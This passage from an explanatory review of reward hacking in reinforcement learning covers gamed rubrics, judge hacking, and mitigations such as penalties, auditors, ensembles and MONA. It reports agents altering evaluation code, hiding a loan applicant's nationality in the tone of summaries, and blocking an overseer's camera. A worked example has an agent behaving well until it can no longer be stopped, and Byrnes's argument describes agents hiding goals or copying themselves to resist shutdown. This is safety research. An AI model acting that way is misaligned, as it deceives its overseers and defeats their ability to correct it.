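Luo and colleagues used the same reasoning to predict what would happen in a second task, in which the arm had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar one. The arm initially chose between the cubes by position. Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. The researchers predicted that training would go wrong only when the wrong cube was in that position. With the wrong cube there, training raised wrong stacks from 20 to 69 per cent. When the cubes were swapped, wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero.

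The problem also carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials for each kind of training, the arm trained on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer 24 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the arm trained on the simulator's record. RoboReward 8B caused much the same problem in simulation, so the problem isn't limited to Robometer. But the experiments cover only two tasks, and both had a plausible wrong object close to the right one.

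### From checkable answers to rubrics

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same choice of rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early version of its 2025 reasoning model R1, with simple rules that checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. It avoided neural reward models because its researchers had found that an agent could hack such a model during large-scale training, and that retraining the model would make the process more expensive and complex. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that R1 popularised rule-based rewards of this kind, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

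Rule-based rewards avoid a language-model judge's errors of judgment, but the rules can still leave things out. For example, a check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. An agent that can use a computer may be able to tamper with the check.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the code that evaluates the work. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6 per cent of cases, and R1-Zero, a sibling model trained heavily with reinforcement learning, took them substantially more often. In 72 per cent of the episodes where a model took a shortcut, its written reasoning included an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate way to solve the problem. Some models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks did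 so more often on harder versions.

Many useful tasks, such as giving medical advice, have no answer that a rule can check, so developers often use an LLM as the grader. According to Yang and colleagues, the grader may be a stronger model or an earlier version of the model being trained. Some systems have one model extract rules and another decide whether each answer follows them.

By 2026 developers were also using *rubrics*, which break the judgment into a list of yes-or-no criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the usual formula:

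R = Σₖ wₖsₖ / Σₖ wₖ

Here sₖ is 1 if the grader finds that the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the criterion's weight. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 3 points for advising a visit to a doctor, 2 for naming the most likely cause and 1 for mentioning side effects. An answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67. If the answer also recommends a dangerous dose, it still earns 0.67, because no criterion covers doses.

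A rubric can fail because the grader credits an answer with meeting a criterion that it doesn't meet, or because the criteria leave out something important. To detect grading errors, *Rubric Dropout* has a stronger model from another family grade the same answers, and counts the criteria that the training grader marks as met but the stronger model marks as unmet. This comparison can't reveal a missing criterion if both graders use the same list.

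*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested for criteria missing from a rubric by comparing judgements made with and without it. After training a model on medical questions with a strong grader, the researchers asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to compare its answers with those it gave before training. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4 per cent when they judged overall quality without it.

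The judges were equally capable in both comparisons, so a weak grader can't explain the reversal. The reversal suggests that the model learned to satisfy the rubric's criteria in ways that made its answers worse on qualities the rubric omitted. But the judgments without a rubric also came from LLMs, which may have their own mistaken preferences about what makes a good medical answer.

In ordinary training, several of a grader's biases may operate at once, so it is hard to tell which one the agent is exploiting. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by planting known biases in a grader. Researchers can then see when an agent begins to exploit a particular bias, and can separate how easily it discovers the bias from how much it can gain by exploiting it. A serious bias may do no harm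 for a long time if the agent seldom produces the kind of answer that triggers it.

### Judges that cannot do the task

A grader without a reference solution has to work out whether an answer is right. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) cites an experiment by Zhou in which language models were trained on school mathematics and an LLM judged their answers without seeing the solutions. The judge passed more answers as training went on, but the share that were correct stayed flat. Judges from other model families passed the same wrong answers.

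*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* also reports that agents hacked weaker judges faster than stronger ones from the same family. Tricks learned against the smallest judge hardly worked on a Llama model from another family, but those learned against some of the other judges partly did. This is some evidence that weak judges have faults of their own and that stronger ones tend to share their remaining faults. All the models compared were small, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest models.

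Computer code poses a harder problem, because a program can pass every test and still not do what the user wanted. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 records of a coding assistant at work, generated by Claude Opus 4.5 and checked by software engineers. Of these, 249 were honest and the rest contained reward hacks of 54 kinds, such as writing code to pass particular tests, or raising a time limit when the user had asked for a faster program.

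GPT-5.2 was the best detector, with an F1 score, which penalises both missed hacks and false alarms, of 45 per cent when it judged each record alone. This rose to 63 per cent when it could compare several records, and including more honest examples in the group helped further. The models were much better at spotting hacks visible in the form of the code than hacks they could recognise only by understanding the task's purpose, while people did well on both.

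These were the leading models of January 2026, and newer ones may do better. The test was also hard by design, since the instructions for generating the records called for subtle hacks that emerged gradually. But training can also produce hacks that are hard to detect, because the agent can try thousands of variations against the same judge, and the reward reinforces the ones the judge misses.

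## Methods for keeping the reward accurate as the agent improves

A judge that misses some hacks can still be a useful guide if the agent never learns those hacks. Some methods therefore keep the agent close to behaviour for which the reward is reliable, or stop training early. Others correct the reward as the agent changes, allow for errors in it, or limit what the agent can gain by exploiting it.

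### Staying close to familiar behaviour

The usual safeguard in training language models is a KL penalty on the agent's action probabilities. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that this penalty measures the wrong thing, because small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations.

A clear example is a simulated diabetes patient whose insulin the agent controls. The true reward reflects the patient's health, while the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. An agent that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as a sensible policy, so the KL penalty stays small. But the shortfall adds up, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

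Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there with how often a trusted *base policy* does. They measure the difference with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average over the agent's visits of

(agent's frequency / base policy's frequency) − 1

If the agent visits a state 100 times as often as the base policy does, each visit contributes 99 to this average. In a KL divergence it would contribute only log 100, or 4.6.

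They also proved a bound on the true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

With a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 2, the true gain is at least 0.25 if χ² is 9. If χ² is 16, the bound falls to −0.5, so the true reward may have dropped. If the agent does something the base policy never does, χ² is infinite, so the bound gives no guarantee.

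Nobody can calculate these frequencies exactly in a large environment, so the researchers trained a second network to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's and estimated the ratio from that network's output. The table shows the true reward in four simulations (higher is better), with the traffic and blood-sugar figures in thousands.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
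|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood sugar | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse that occurred without a penalty. In the blood-sugar task, only the χ² penalty improved on the base policy, and it performed almost as well as training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, the χ² penalty achieved 11 per cent of the possible gain, probably because much better policies were too far from the base policy.

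These results use the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward. A designer who doesn't know it would have to estimate r, since in theory the right strength is proportional to √(1 − r²). The choice between states and actions matters for agents that take many steps, but not for a chatbot that answers a single message.

### Stopping before the true reward falls

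Another way to limit the damage is to stop training at the right moment. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use geometry to explain when that moment comes. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.)

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. With these frequencies as coordinates, the possible policies fill a many-sided solid, and each reward is a direction in which the return rises. Training on the proxy reward first moves the policy straight in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Because frequencies can't go below zero, the policy eventually reaches a face of the solid and has to move along it. This new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the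 true reward.

Suppose the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which training is moving the policy. The true reward could then be up to φ + θ away from that direction, so it may be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy's gain per unit of movement is proportional to cos φ, which gives a simple rule. Stop when

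proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit

If θ is 10 degrees, training stops when the proxy's rate of increase falls to 17 per cent of its maximum, and if θ is 40 degrees, it stops at 64 per cent.

In tests on many small environments, such as grids and randomly generated problems, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. The stopping rule prevented all of these falls, but the agent lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because training has to stop as soon as any reward within the angle might fall. About four-fifths of the runs had no fall to prevent, so the rule is worth using mainly where a fall would do serious harm.

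If the designers underestimate θ, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgments or from the amount of data used to learn the reward. In large environments, measuring how far the policy has moved also takes a lot of computation and is imprecise.

Neither early stopping nor a penalty makes the reward more accurate, and both keep the agent from reaching good behaviour further from its starting point.

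### Updating the reward

Developers can revise the reward as the agent's behaviour changes, much as ROSKA does with reward code. For a learned reward, they collect the agent's newest behaviour, have people or an LLM label it, and retrain the reward model on the larger dataset. The model then has data on the states the agent now visits.

In *MONA* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues call this kind of repair "patching" and note that it works only if the overseer can recognise the bad behaviour. Relabelling the drawer videos with Robometer, for example, would have repeated Robometer's own mistake. Wang and colleagues warn that an agent and a judge that keep adapting to each other can end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

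A more active approach is to search for exploits before training the final agent. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this by training two models against each other while keeping the reward model fixed. The Hacker, a language model, learns to write answers that score highly and also pass as genuine. The Auditor, a small network, learns to detect these exploits from the reward model's internal activations, which contain more information than the final score.

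The Auditor's examples of genuine answers come from the original preference data, and the researchers checked them against separate measures of success. Its examples of exploits come from the Hacker. Some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers are good, so the system looks for answers that score higher than the preferred one but have activations unlike those of a typical good answer.

Developers then train the real agent on the reward

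score × A^γ

where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and γ sets how strict the system is. Beigi and colleagues tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 and 0.89, while the Auditor's estimates averaged 0.89 and 0.21. With γ at 2, answers at those two averages would keep 79 and 4 per cent of their reward.

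The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Code that games the tests | Coding problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
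| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two methods both learned from the Hacker's answers, so the difference between them comes from how they used those answers. Beigi and colleagues' explanation is that retraining is a one-time fix, which the agent can eventually get around. But they also froze the Auditor before training the final agent, so the agent might get around it too in a longer run. Even with the Auditor, the agent gamed the tests almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning.

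The Auditor is also less reliable on kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on. When the researchers trained it on sycophancy or needlessly long answers, it detected code gaming only slightly better than chance. The Hacker's behaviour carried over more easily from one kind of exploit to another. Training it only on code gaming raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 per cent.

### Combining several reward models

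If different reward models make different mistakes, developers can train several and trust a high score only when the models agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared averaging the scores with two more cautious rules. One takes the lowest score, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Here is how the rules would treat two imaginary answers:

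| Answer | Five models' scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 7, 9, 2, 8 | 6.8 | 2 | 3.7 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6.0 |

Averaging favours A, and the cautious rules favour B. The cautious rules make the better choice if the fourth model has detected a real fault in A, but if that model is wrong, they reject the better answer.

Coste and colleagues trained five small reward models on the same data from different random starting points, with a quarter of the labels reversed to imitate human disagreement. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a much larger reward model supplied the true reward. When the system chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, ensembles did about 75 per cent better than a single reward model. Averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but the cautious rules did not.

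In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used real human preferences and found clearer limits to ensembles of reward models. Their ensembles worked better when each model came from a separate pretraining run than when all five shared one, but some mistakes were common to every model. Agents trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Taking the lowest score worked worse than the other ways of combining the models' scores.

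*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a guarantee for ensembles whose members have no systematic bias, but notes that models built from the same base may share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says that using different models doesn't guarantee different errors, because optimisation may lead the agent to exploit the errors they share. A cautious reward can also give the agent too little to learn from, as happened with the robot arm trained on the lowest of three LLM-written rewards.

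### Reading a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) uses a single written reward to infer what its designer probably wanted. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that leads to good behaviour in the training situations they had in mind. The reward is therefore evidence of what the designer wanted in those situations, but not in situations they never considered.

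In their model, the probability that a designer chooses a particular proxy is proportional to

exp(β × true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training)

where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose a robot has to reach a target and loses 1 point for time on every square it crosses. The designer may also object to grass, at 2 extra points per square, and to lava, at 10. The robot initially gives each objection a 50% probability. The training map has no lava and offers two routes, one over three squares of grass and the other over five squares of dirt. The designer chooses between two rewards, neither of which includes a penalty for lava, and picks the one that penalises grass. This sends the robot over the dirt, whereas the reward without a grass penalty would send it over the grass.

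| Designer's view of grass | True return, grass route | True return, dirt route | Chance of choosing the grass penalty (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to it | −9 | −5 | 98% |
| Doesn't mind it | −3 | −5 | 12% |

The robot should now be 89 per cent sure that the designer objects to grass, since 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12) ≈ 0.89. The probability for lava stays at 50 per cent, because the designer would have made the same choice either way.

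On a new map, the robot can cross three squares, one of them lava, or take a detour over six squares of dirt. If it follows the reward literally, the lava route has a penalty of 3 and the detour a penalty of 6, so it drives into the lava. If it assigns a 50 per cent chance to lava being bad, the lava route has a penalty of either 3 or 13, an average of 8, so it takes the detour. With only a 20 per cent chance, the average would be 5, and the robot would have to plan for the worst case to avoid the lava.

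Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot plan for the worst case, and in simple grid worlds it reliably avoided lava that the designer had forgotten to account for. In a harder version, where the robot received 50 raw measurements per square and no label for lava, it still did much better than a robot that followed the reward literally. Both robots did worse when the designer wrote the reward using a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

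A robot that plans for the worst also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The researchers suggest asking the designer about such things. The method needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the possibilities the robot considers, and it has to solve many planning problems. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by combining rewards written separately for several environments. If one of these environments contained lava, the robot could learn from the designer's reward for it whether to avoid lava.

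By the same reasoning, a reward program that Eureka selected in a simulator is only weak evidence about what people want from a robot in a real room.

### Removing the incentive to plan an exploit

Some exploits take several steps, with an early action setting up a later reward. Farquhar and colleagues try to prevent them by changing what the agent optimises, using a method called *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA).

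An ordinary agent maximises its whole return. A MONA agent chooses each action to maximise only

reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's prediction of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens next. The agent can still follow a long plan, but only if each step looks worthwhile to the overseer. The agent gains nothing from a step that secretly makes a later reward easier to get.

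Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and the program's reward depends on passing those tests. Thorough tests earn 0.9, and the program written after them earns 0.6. Trivial tests earn 0.8, but any program can pass them and earn 1. An ordinary agent that doesn't discount future rewards learns to write trivial tests, because the two steps then earn 1.8 in total instead of 1.5. A MONA agent learns to write thorough tests, because its choice of tests is trained only on the reward for the tests themselves, which is 0.9 instead of 0.8.

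Farquhar and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, first prompting it to program badly so that it had room to improve. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but all had the same answer, which made them easy to pass. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on tests that neither agent had trained on. Both agents received the same rewards at each step, so the difference came only from how far into the future rewards were counted during training.

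In another experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, with a penalty for mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used the summary to make a decision. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality. The ordinary agent may not have been trying to evade the penalty, however, because it still hid nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

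The third experiment used a grid world where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. An agent that planned far enough ahead used another box to block the camera that would have ended the episode, then pushed in both boxes for extra reward. The MONA agent didn't do this. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, it had to plan further ahead to complete the task, but it could still do so without blocking the camera.

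The protection works only if approval does not depend on results. In the loan task, the researchers also tried basing approval on the decisions of a fixed copy of the agent. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of its summaries, and the hidden use of nationality returned.

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take only one step. In the coding task, the agent could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. Designers therefore have to divide the task into steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately.

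The agent also loses good plans whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. In early 2025, they thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

### Restricting how the network changes

Some recent methods act on the training updates. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that the main direction of change in a model's weights stayed fairly steady during normal training but shifted much more when the model was learning to hack the reward.

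One method first trains a model briefly on clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights move. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of each update that lies along those directions. For example, if clean training moved the weights east, an update pointing north-east would lose its northward part.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems with a loophole in the prompt. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model exploited the loophole within about 50 steps. Its true reward peaked at 0.51 and fell to zero after two passes through the data. With the restricted updates, the true reward after two passes was between 0.51 and 0.53, depending on how many directions the researchers kept. Keeping fewer directions delayed hacking more but left the model less freedom to learn.

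This is a preliminary study of one small model, and it assumes that the clean examples cover the changes the agent needs. That is less likely if the agent has to learn something very different from those examples. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, reduce the reward when a model's internal activations suggest that it is taking a shortcut.

### Where an outside signal comes from

All of these methods need some information about the true objective that doesn't come from the LLM's reward. If one LLM wrote the reward, labelled new behaviour and approved each plan, the same mistake could go undetected in all three.

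Demonstrations and trusted earlier policies are often the easiest source of a base policy or clean training examples, but they show only what their makers knew how to do.

People can also check the LLM's reward by scoring a random sample of the agent's behaviour themselves. If the reward has a correlation of 0.8 with people's scores on 100 examples, the standard approximation implies that the correlation over all the agent's behaviour is probably between 0.72 and 0.86. This estimate is precise enough to roughly set the strength of the χ² penalty, but a sample of 100 would probably miss a rare exploit. The people scoring can also be fooled, and they may not understand what a more skilled agent is doing.

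Some tasks can be checked exactly, for example with Lean for proofs, a simulator's record of which drawer opened, or tests that the agent can't see. Robots can be checked with physical tests, though these are slower. None of these checks can detect failures outside what it measures.

Developers also have to decide how much of this information to use for training. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent trained against an imperfect monitor may learn to evade it, much as bacteria become resistant to a weak antibiotic. If developers keep some checks out of training, they can notice when the reward is rising but real performance is falling, and return to an earlier version of the agent. However, if they use the same checks to choose among many versions, they will start to favour agents that exploit flaws in those checks, so they will need new ones from time to time.

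## Whether a language model can keep guiding a stronger agent

Keeping some checks out of training works only while the agent can't fool them, and many tasks have no such check. For those tasks, some researchers would rely less on human or LLM judgment and more on measuring the results of the agent's actions. Others think nobody yet knows how to write a safe reward for an agent that can plan ways to avoid being corrected.

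### Rewards taken from consequences

Silver and Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), object to *prejudgement*, their term for having an expert rate what an agent proposes, such as a training programme or an experiment, before anyone has seen the result. An agent trained on such ratings can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues, which limits its performance. Experts scoring AlphaGo's moves one at a time would probably have marked Move 37 down.

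Silver and Sutton want *grounded* rewards instead, which are based on the measured consequences of an agent's actions. A language tutor could be rewarded based on exam results, and a health assistant based on heart rate and sleep. People can still supply some of these measurements. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

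This objection affects some uses of an LLM more than others. An LLM that approves each step of a plan in advance, as an overseer does in MONA, prejudges it. Eureka's reward code is grounded because it calculates the reward from what happened in the simulator. A video judge falls between the two because it sees the finished attempt but still has to judge its quality.

No single measurement can stand for everything a user might want. Silver and Sutton therefore sketch a reward function that is itself a neural network. The user asks for help with fitness, say, and the network combines heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The user's later satisfaction is then used to adjust the network. Their chapter gives no formula, but on one reading the network chooses weights for a long list of measurements:

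reward = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The agent learns to maximise this sum, while a slower process changes the weights to make the user more satisfied. Eureka's search has the same two levels, with the success metric in place of the user's satisfaction. An LLM could plausibly choose the weights, since LLMs already turn a sentence into a reward formula. The scheme also shares Eureka's weakness, because if users are satisfied by something bad for them, the slower process will shift the weights to produce more of it.

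Silver and Sutton think the scheme could make agents safer in some ways. If a system were told to make paperclips, people would become concerned long before it had used up the Earth's resources, and the reward could change in response. They also expect the slowness of real-world experiments to limit how fast such systems improve themselves. But they acknowledge that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, that the agents' reasoning may be harder to interpret, and that the scheme doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

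Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, and Sutton's Oak Lab now pursue agents that learn mainly from experience.

### Byrnes's objection

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably consist of reinforcement-learning agents. He works on aligning such agents and thinks this reward scheme would make them dangerous.

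He starts with the individual rewards. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, a capable agent could take the tracker and attach it to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If it depends on a Spanish exam, the agent could bribe the examiner. Adding the user's feedback gives the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user. Byrnes reads the proposal as a choice among reward functions with perhaps 100 adjustable weights, which he calls "a 100-dimensional snake pit". A better way of choosing among these functions doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

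Skalse and colleagues proved that almost any proxy reward is hackable if the agent can use any policy, which partly supports this step. But a hackable reward does harm only if the agent can find and carry out the exploit. A phone app, for example, can't put anything on a paint shaker. Byrnes gives examples of how such rewards could fail, but he doesn't prove that every combination must. He asks anyone who disagrees to write down a reward function so that he can explain how an agent would game it.

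Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning works, even though rewards are easy to game, because developers train an agent, see what it does, and change the reward or the environment if they don't like the result. For example, OpenAI could have fixed the boat by rewarding it for passing waypoints. Byrnes expects this trial and error to keep working for quite a while and to produce profitable systems.

Byrnes argues that this training loop stops working when an agent is good enough at real-world planning to treat correction as one more obstacle. Just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch, an agent that expects its developers to shut it down or edit it might hide its goals or copy itself to another computer. Warning signs may appear first, such as clumsy attempts at deception, but Byrnes worries that developers would use the same loop to train these away and believe they had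 solved the problem.

Byrnes also doubts that such an agent would be kind to people without a special effort to make it so. An LLM picks up human habits directly from predicting human text, but an agent that learns by trial and error can find out what people want without coming to want it, much as a hunter can understand an animal without caring about it. He thinks a reward that would make an agent care about people probably exists, but that nobody has found it.

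In a later discussion, Byrnes applied the same argument to Text2Reward, in which a user comments on the agent's behaviour and an LLM rewrites the reward code. He sees this mostly as the usual loop with an LLM doing some of the work, so he expects it to fail at the same point. He also thinks people shouldn't expect an LLM to write a good reward from the start, because finding one that is safe for a very capable agent is an unsolved conceptual problem.

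### Which agents could plan around correction

A made-up example shows how much this depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose an agent can earn 0.5 a day by behaving as intended, or 1 a day by exploiting a flaw in its reward. If it exploits the flaw now, its developers notice after 10 days and stop it, and it earns nothing more. If it behaves as intended for 100 days first, they will no longer be able to stop it. The table gives the return from each choice for two daily discount factors.

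| Strategy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit the flaw now, then be stopped | 6.5 | 9.6 |
| Behave as intended forever | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Behave well for 100 days, then exploit the flaw | 5.0 | 68.3 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent exploits the flaw immediately, while the developers can still fix it. With γ at 0.99, it earns the most reward by waiting 100 days, until the developers can no longer fix the flaw, and during that time it behaves exactly like an agent that has no such plan.

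Waiting benefits the agent only under demanding conditions. Its return has to extend past the point where developers would step in. It has to know that they might step in and have some way to stop them. It also has to work all this out in advance, because it can't learn to take over by trial and error.

A simulated hand that Eureka trains to spin a pen meets none of these conditions. Its return ends with the episode, its observations contain nothing about the researchers, and none of its movements can affect whether they edit the reward, however good it gets at spinning pens. Byrnes's argument about resisting correction therefore doesn't apply to narrow simulated agents like this one, though they can still game their rewards, as Motif's agent did when it fooled the check for the oracle.

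Byrnes considers a different kind of agent, one that makes long-term plans in the real world and never stops learning. In the comments on his post, he says continual learning would fix most cases of goal misgeneralisation, because an agent that tries a mistaken plan finds out that the plan earns little reward. The exceptions are actions that can't be undone, such as the agent editing its own reward, and situations the agent deliberately avoids.

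LLMs that operate computers fall between the pen-spinning hand and this kind of agent. They have learned what developers and graders are, and some can act on the internet, but their training mostly rewards one task at a time.

Designers could keep the agent's horizon short, as in MONA. Byrnes accepts that this might remove much of the agent's motive to resist, but he finds MONA too limiting because he thinks it would also give up the long-term planning that makes such agents valuable. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover strategies that people wouldn't think of, while MONA is meant to prevent agents from carrying out plans that people can't evaluate. Byrnes sees these as the same ability, which improves the agent's performance but makes it less safe.

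One commenter on the post suggested that developers might have to solve the problem before agents became very capable. An agent that fakes good results is of little use for research, so progress could stall until somebody found a lasting fix for reward gaming. Byrnes replied that a much cruder method would be enough for many purposes. A person could hold a reward button and press it only when sure that the work had succeeded, for example after money had reached the bank and passed some checks. The agent would do useful work until it could seize the button. He doesn't think the method would produce good alignment research, because people can believe wrong arguments about alignment, and the agent would learn to persuade them.

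### A judge that could not solve the maze

People who are more hopeful about LLM guidance often point out that judging a result is easier than producing it. For example, most people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in or near the upper right corner. The game correctly rewarded the mouse for reaching the cheese, but the mouse learned to head for the corner.

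Two-thirds of the way through training, the researchers paused, gave GPT-4 text examples of the mouse's attempts and asked how the training might fail in other mazes. In 80 per cent of the queries, GPT-4 pointed out that the mouse had no way to tell the cheese from its usual location. One of its suggestions was to vary the cheese's location.

The researchers then put the cheese in random places, recorded 158 attempts and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of them. GPT-4 chose the second attempt in a pair more often than the first, so the researchers asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They fitted a reward model to these preferences and used it for the rest of the mouse's training, which took place in the original mazes.

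The mouse still found the cheese reliably in those mazes. In new mazes, it did better than a mouse trained only on the game's reward at seven of the corner-region sizes tested, and about as well at the others. The improvement was greatest for medium-sized regions. With a region of size 1, the feedback didn't help, because the cheese and the corner were indistinguishable in training. When the region was large, the mouse learned a fairly general goal without the feedback.

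GPT-4 solved only 10 per cent of the 50 mazes it attempted, though none needed more than three moves. But it judged correctly 77 per cent of the time whether a recorded path had reached the cheese. Half of the paths had, so guessing would have scored about 50 per cent.

This is good evidence that a guide can correct an agent that is more skilled at the task, but the case was a favourable one. The text gave the position of the cheese and every step the mouse took, so a short program could have checked the paths perfectly. The mouse also had no way to make a failed path look successful.

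A related argument is that the judge can be as capable as the agent. Developers already build reward models from large language models, and learned classifiers such as spam filters work well even though people try to get past them. Byrnes answers that a judge can penalise only the lies it detects, so it rewards honesty and undetected lying equally. He adds that a judge also cannot observe what an agent would do with an opportunity it has never had. Developers can set up fake opportunities, which he considers a useful but not sufficient check. People improved spam filters by noticing what got through, and he expects that feedback loop to fail with agents.

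He also argues that a judge able to match a powerful agent's planning must itself be a powerful planner, so developers would have to align the judge first. This seems less certain, because checking a plan may take much less foresight than inventing it, and a model that answers one question about a transcript may not need long-term goals of its own.

Another hope is that LLMs can apply norms stated in plain language, so that nobody has to turn "don't make the user miserable" into a formula. Byrnes replies that putting a learned judge in the reward function changes how an agent can game the reward but doesn't prevent gaming. The evidence is mixed. Motif's LLM discouraged agents from killing their pets, although nobody had instructed it to, but another LLM judge rewarded an agent for writing only "Thought process:". An LLM may interpret a norm correctly and still apply it badly to answers that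 an agent has learned to write to get a high score from it.

### Strong models trained by weak ones

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to study supervision by a less capable guide, which they called *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They used a small language model to train a large one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure:

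1. Fine-tune a small model on correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a large model on the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes. This is the strong student.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, measures how far the student gets from the supervisor's level towards the ceiling:

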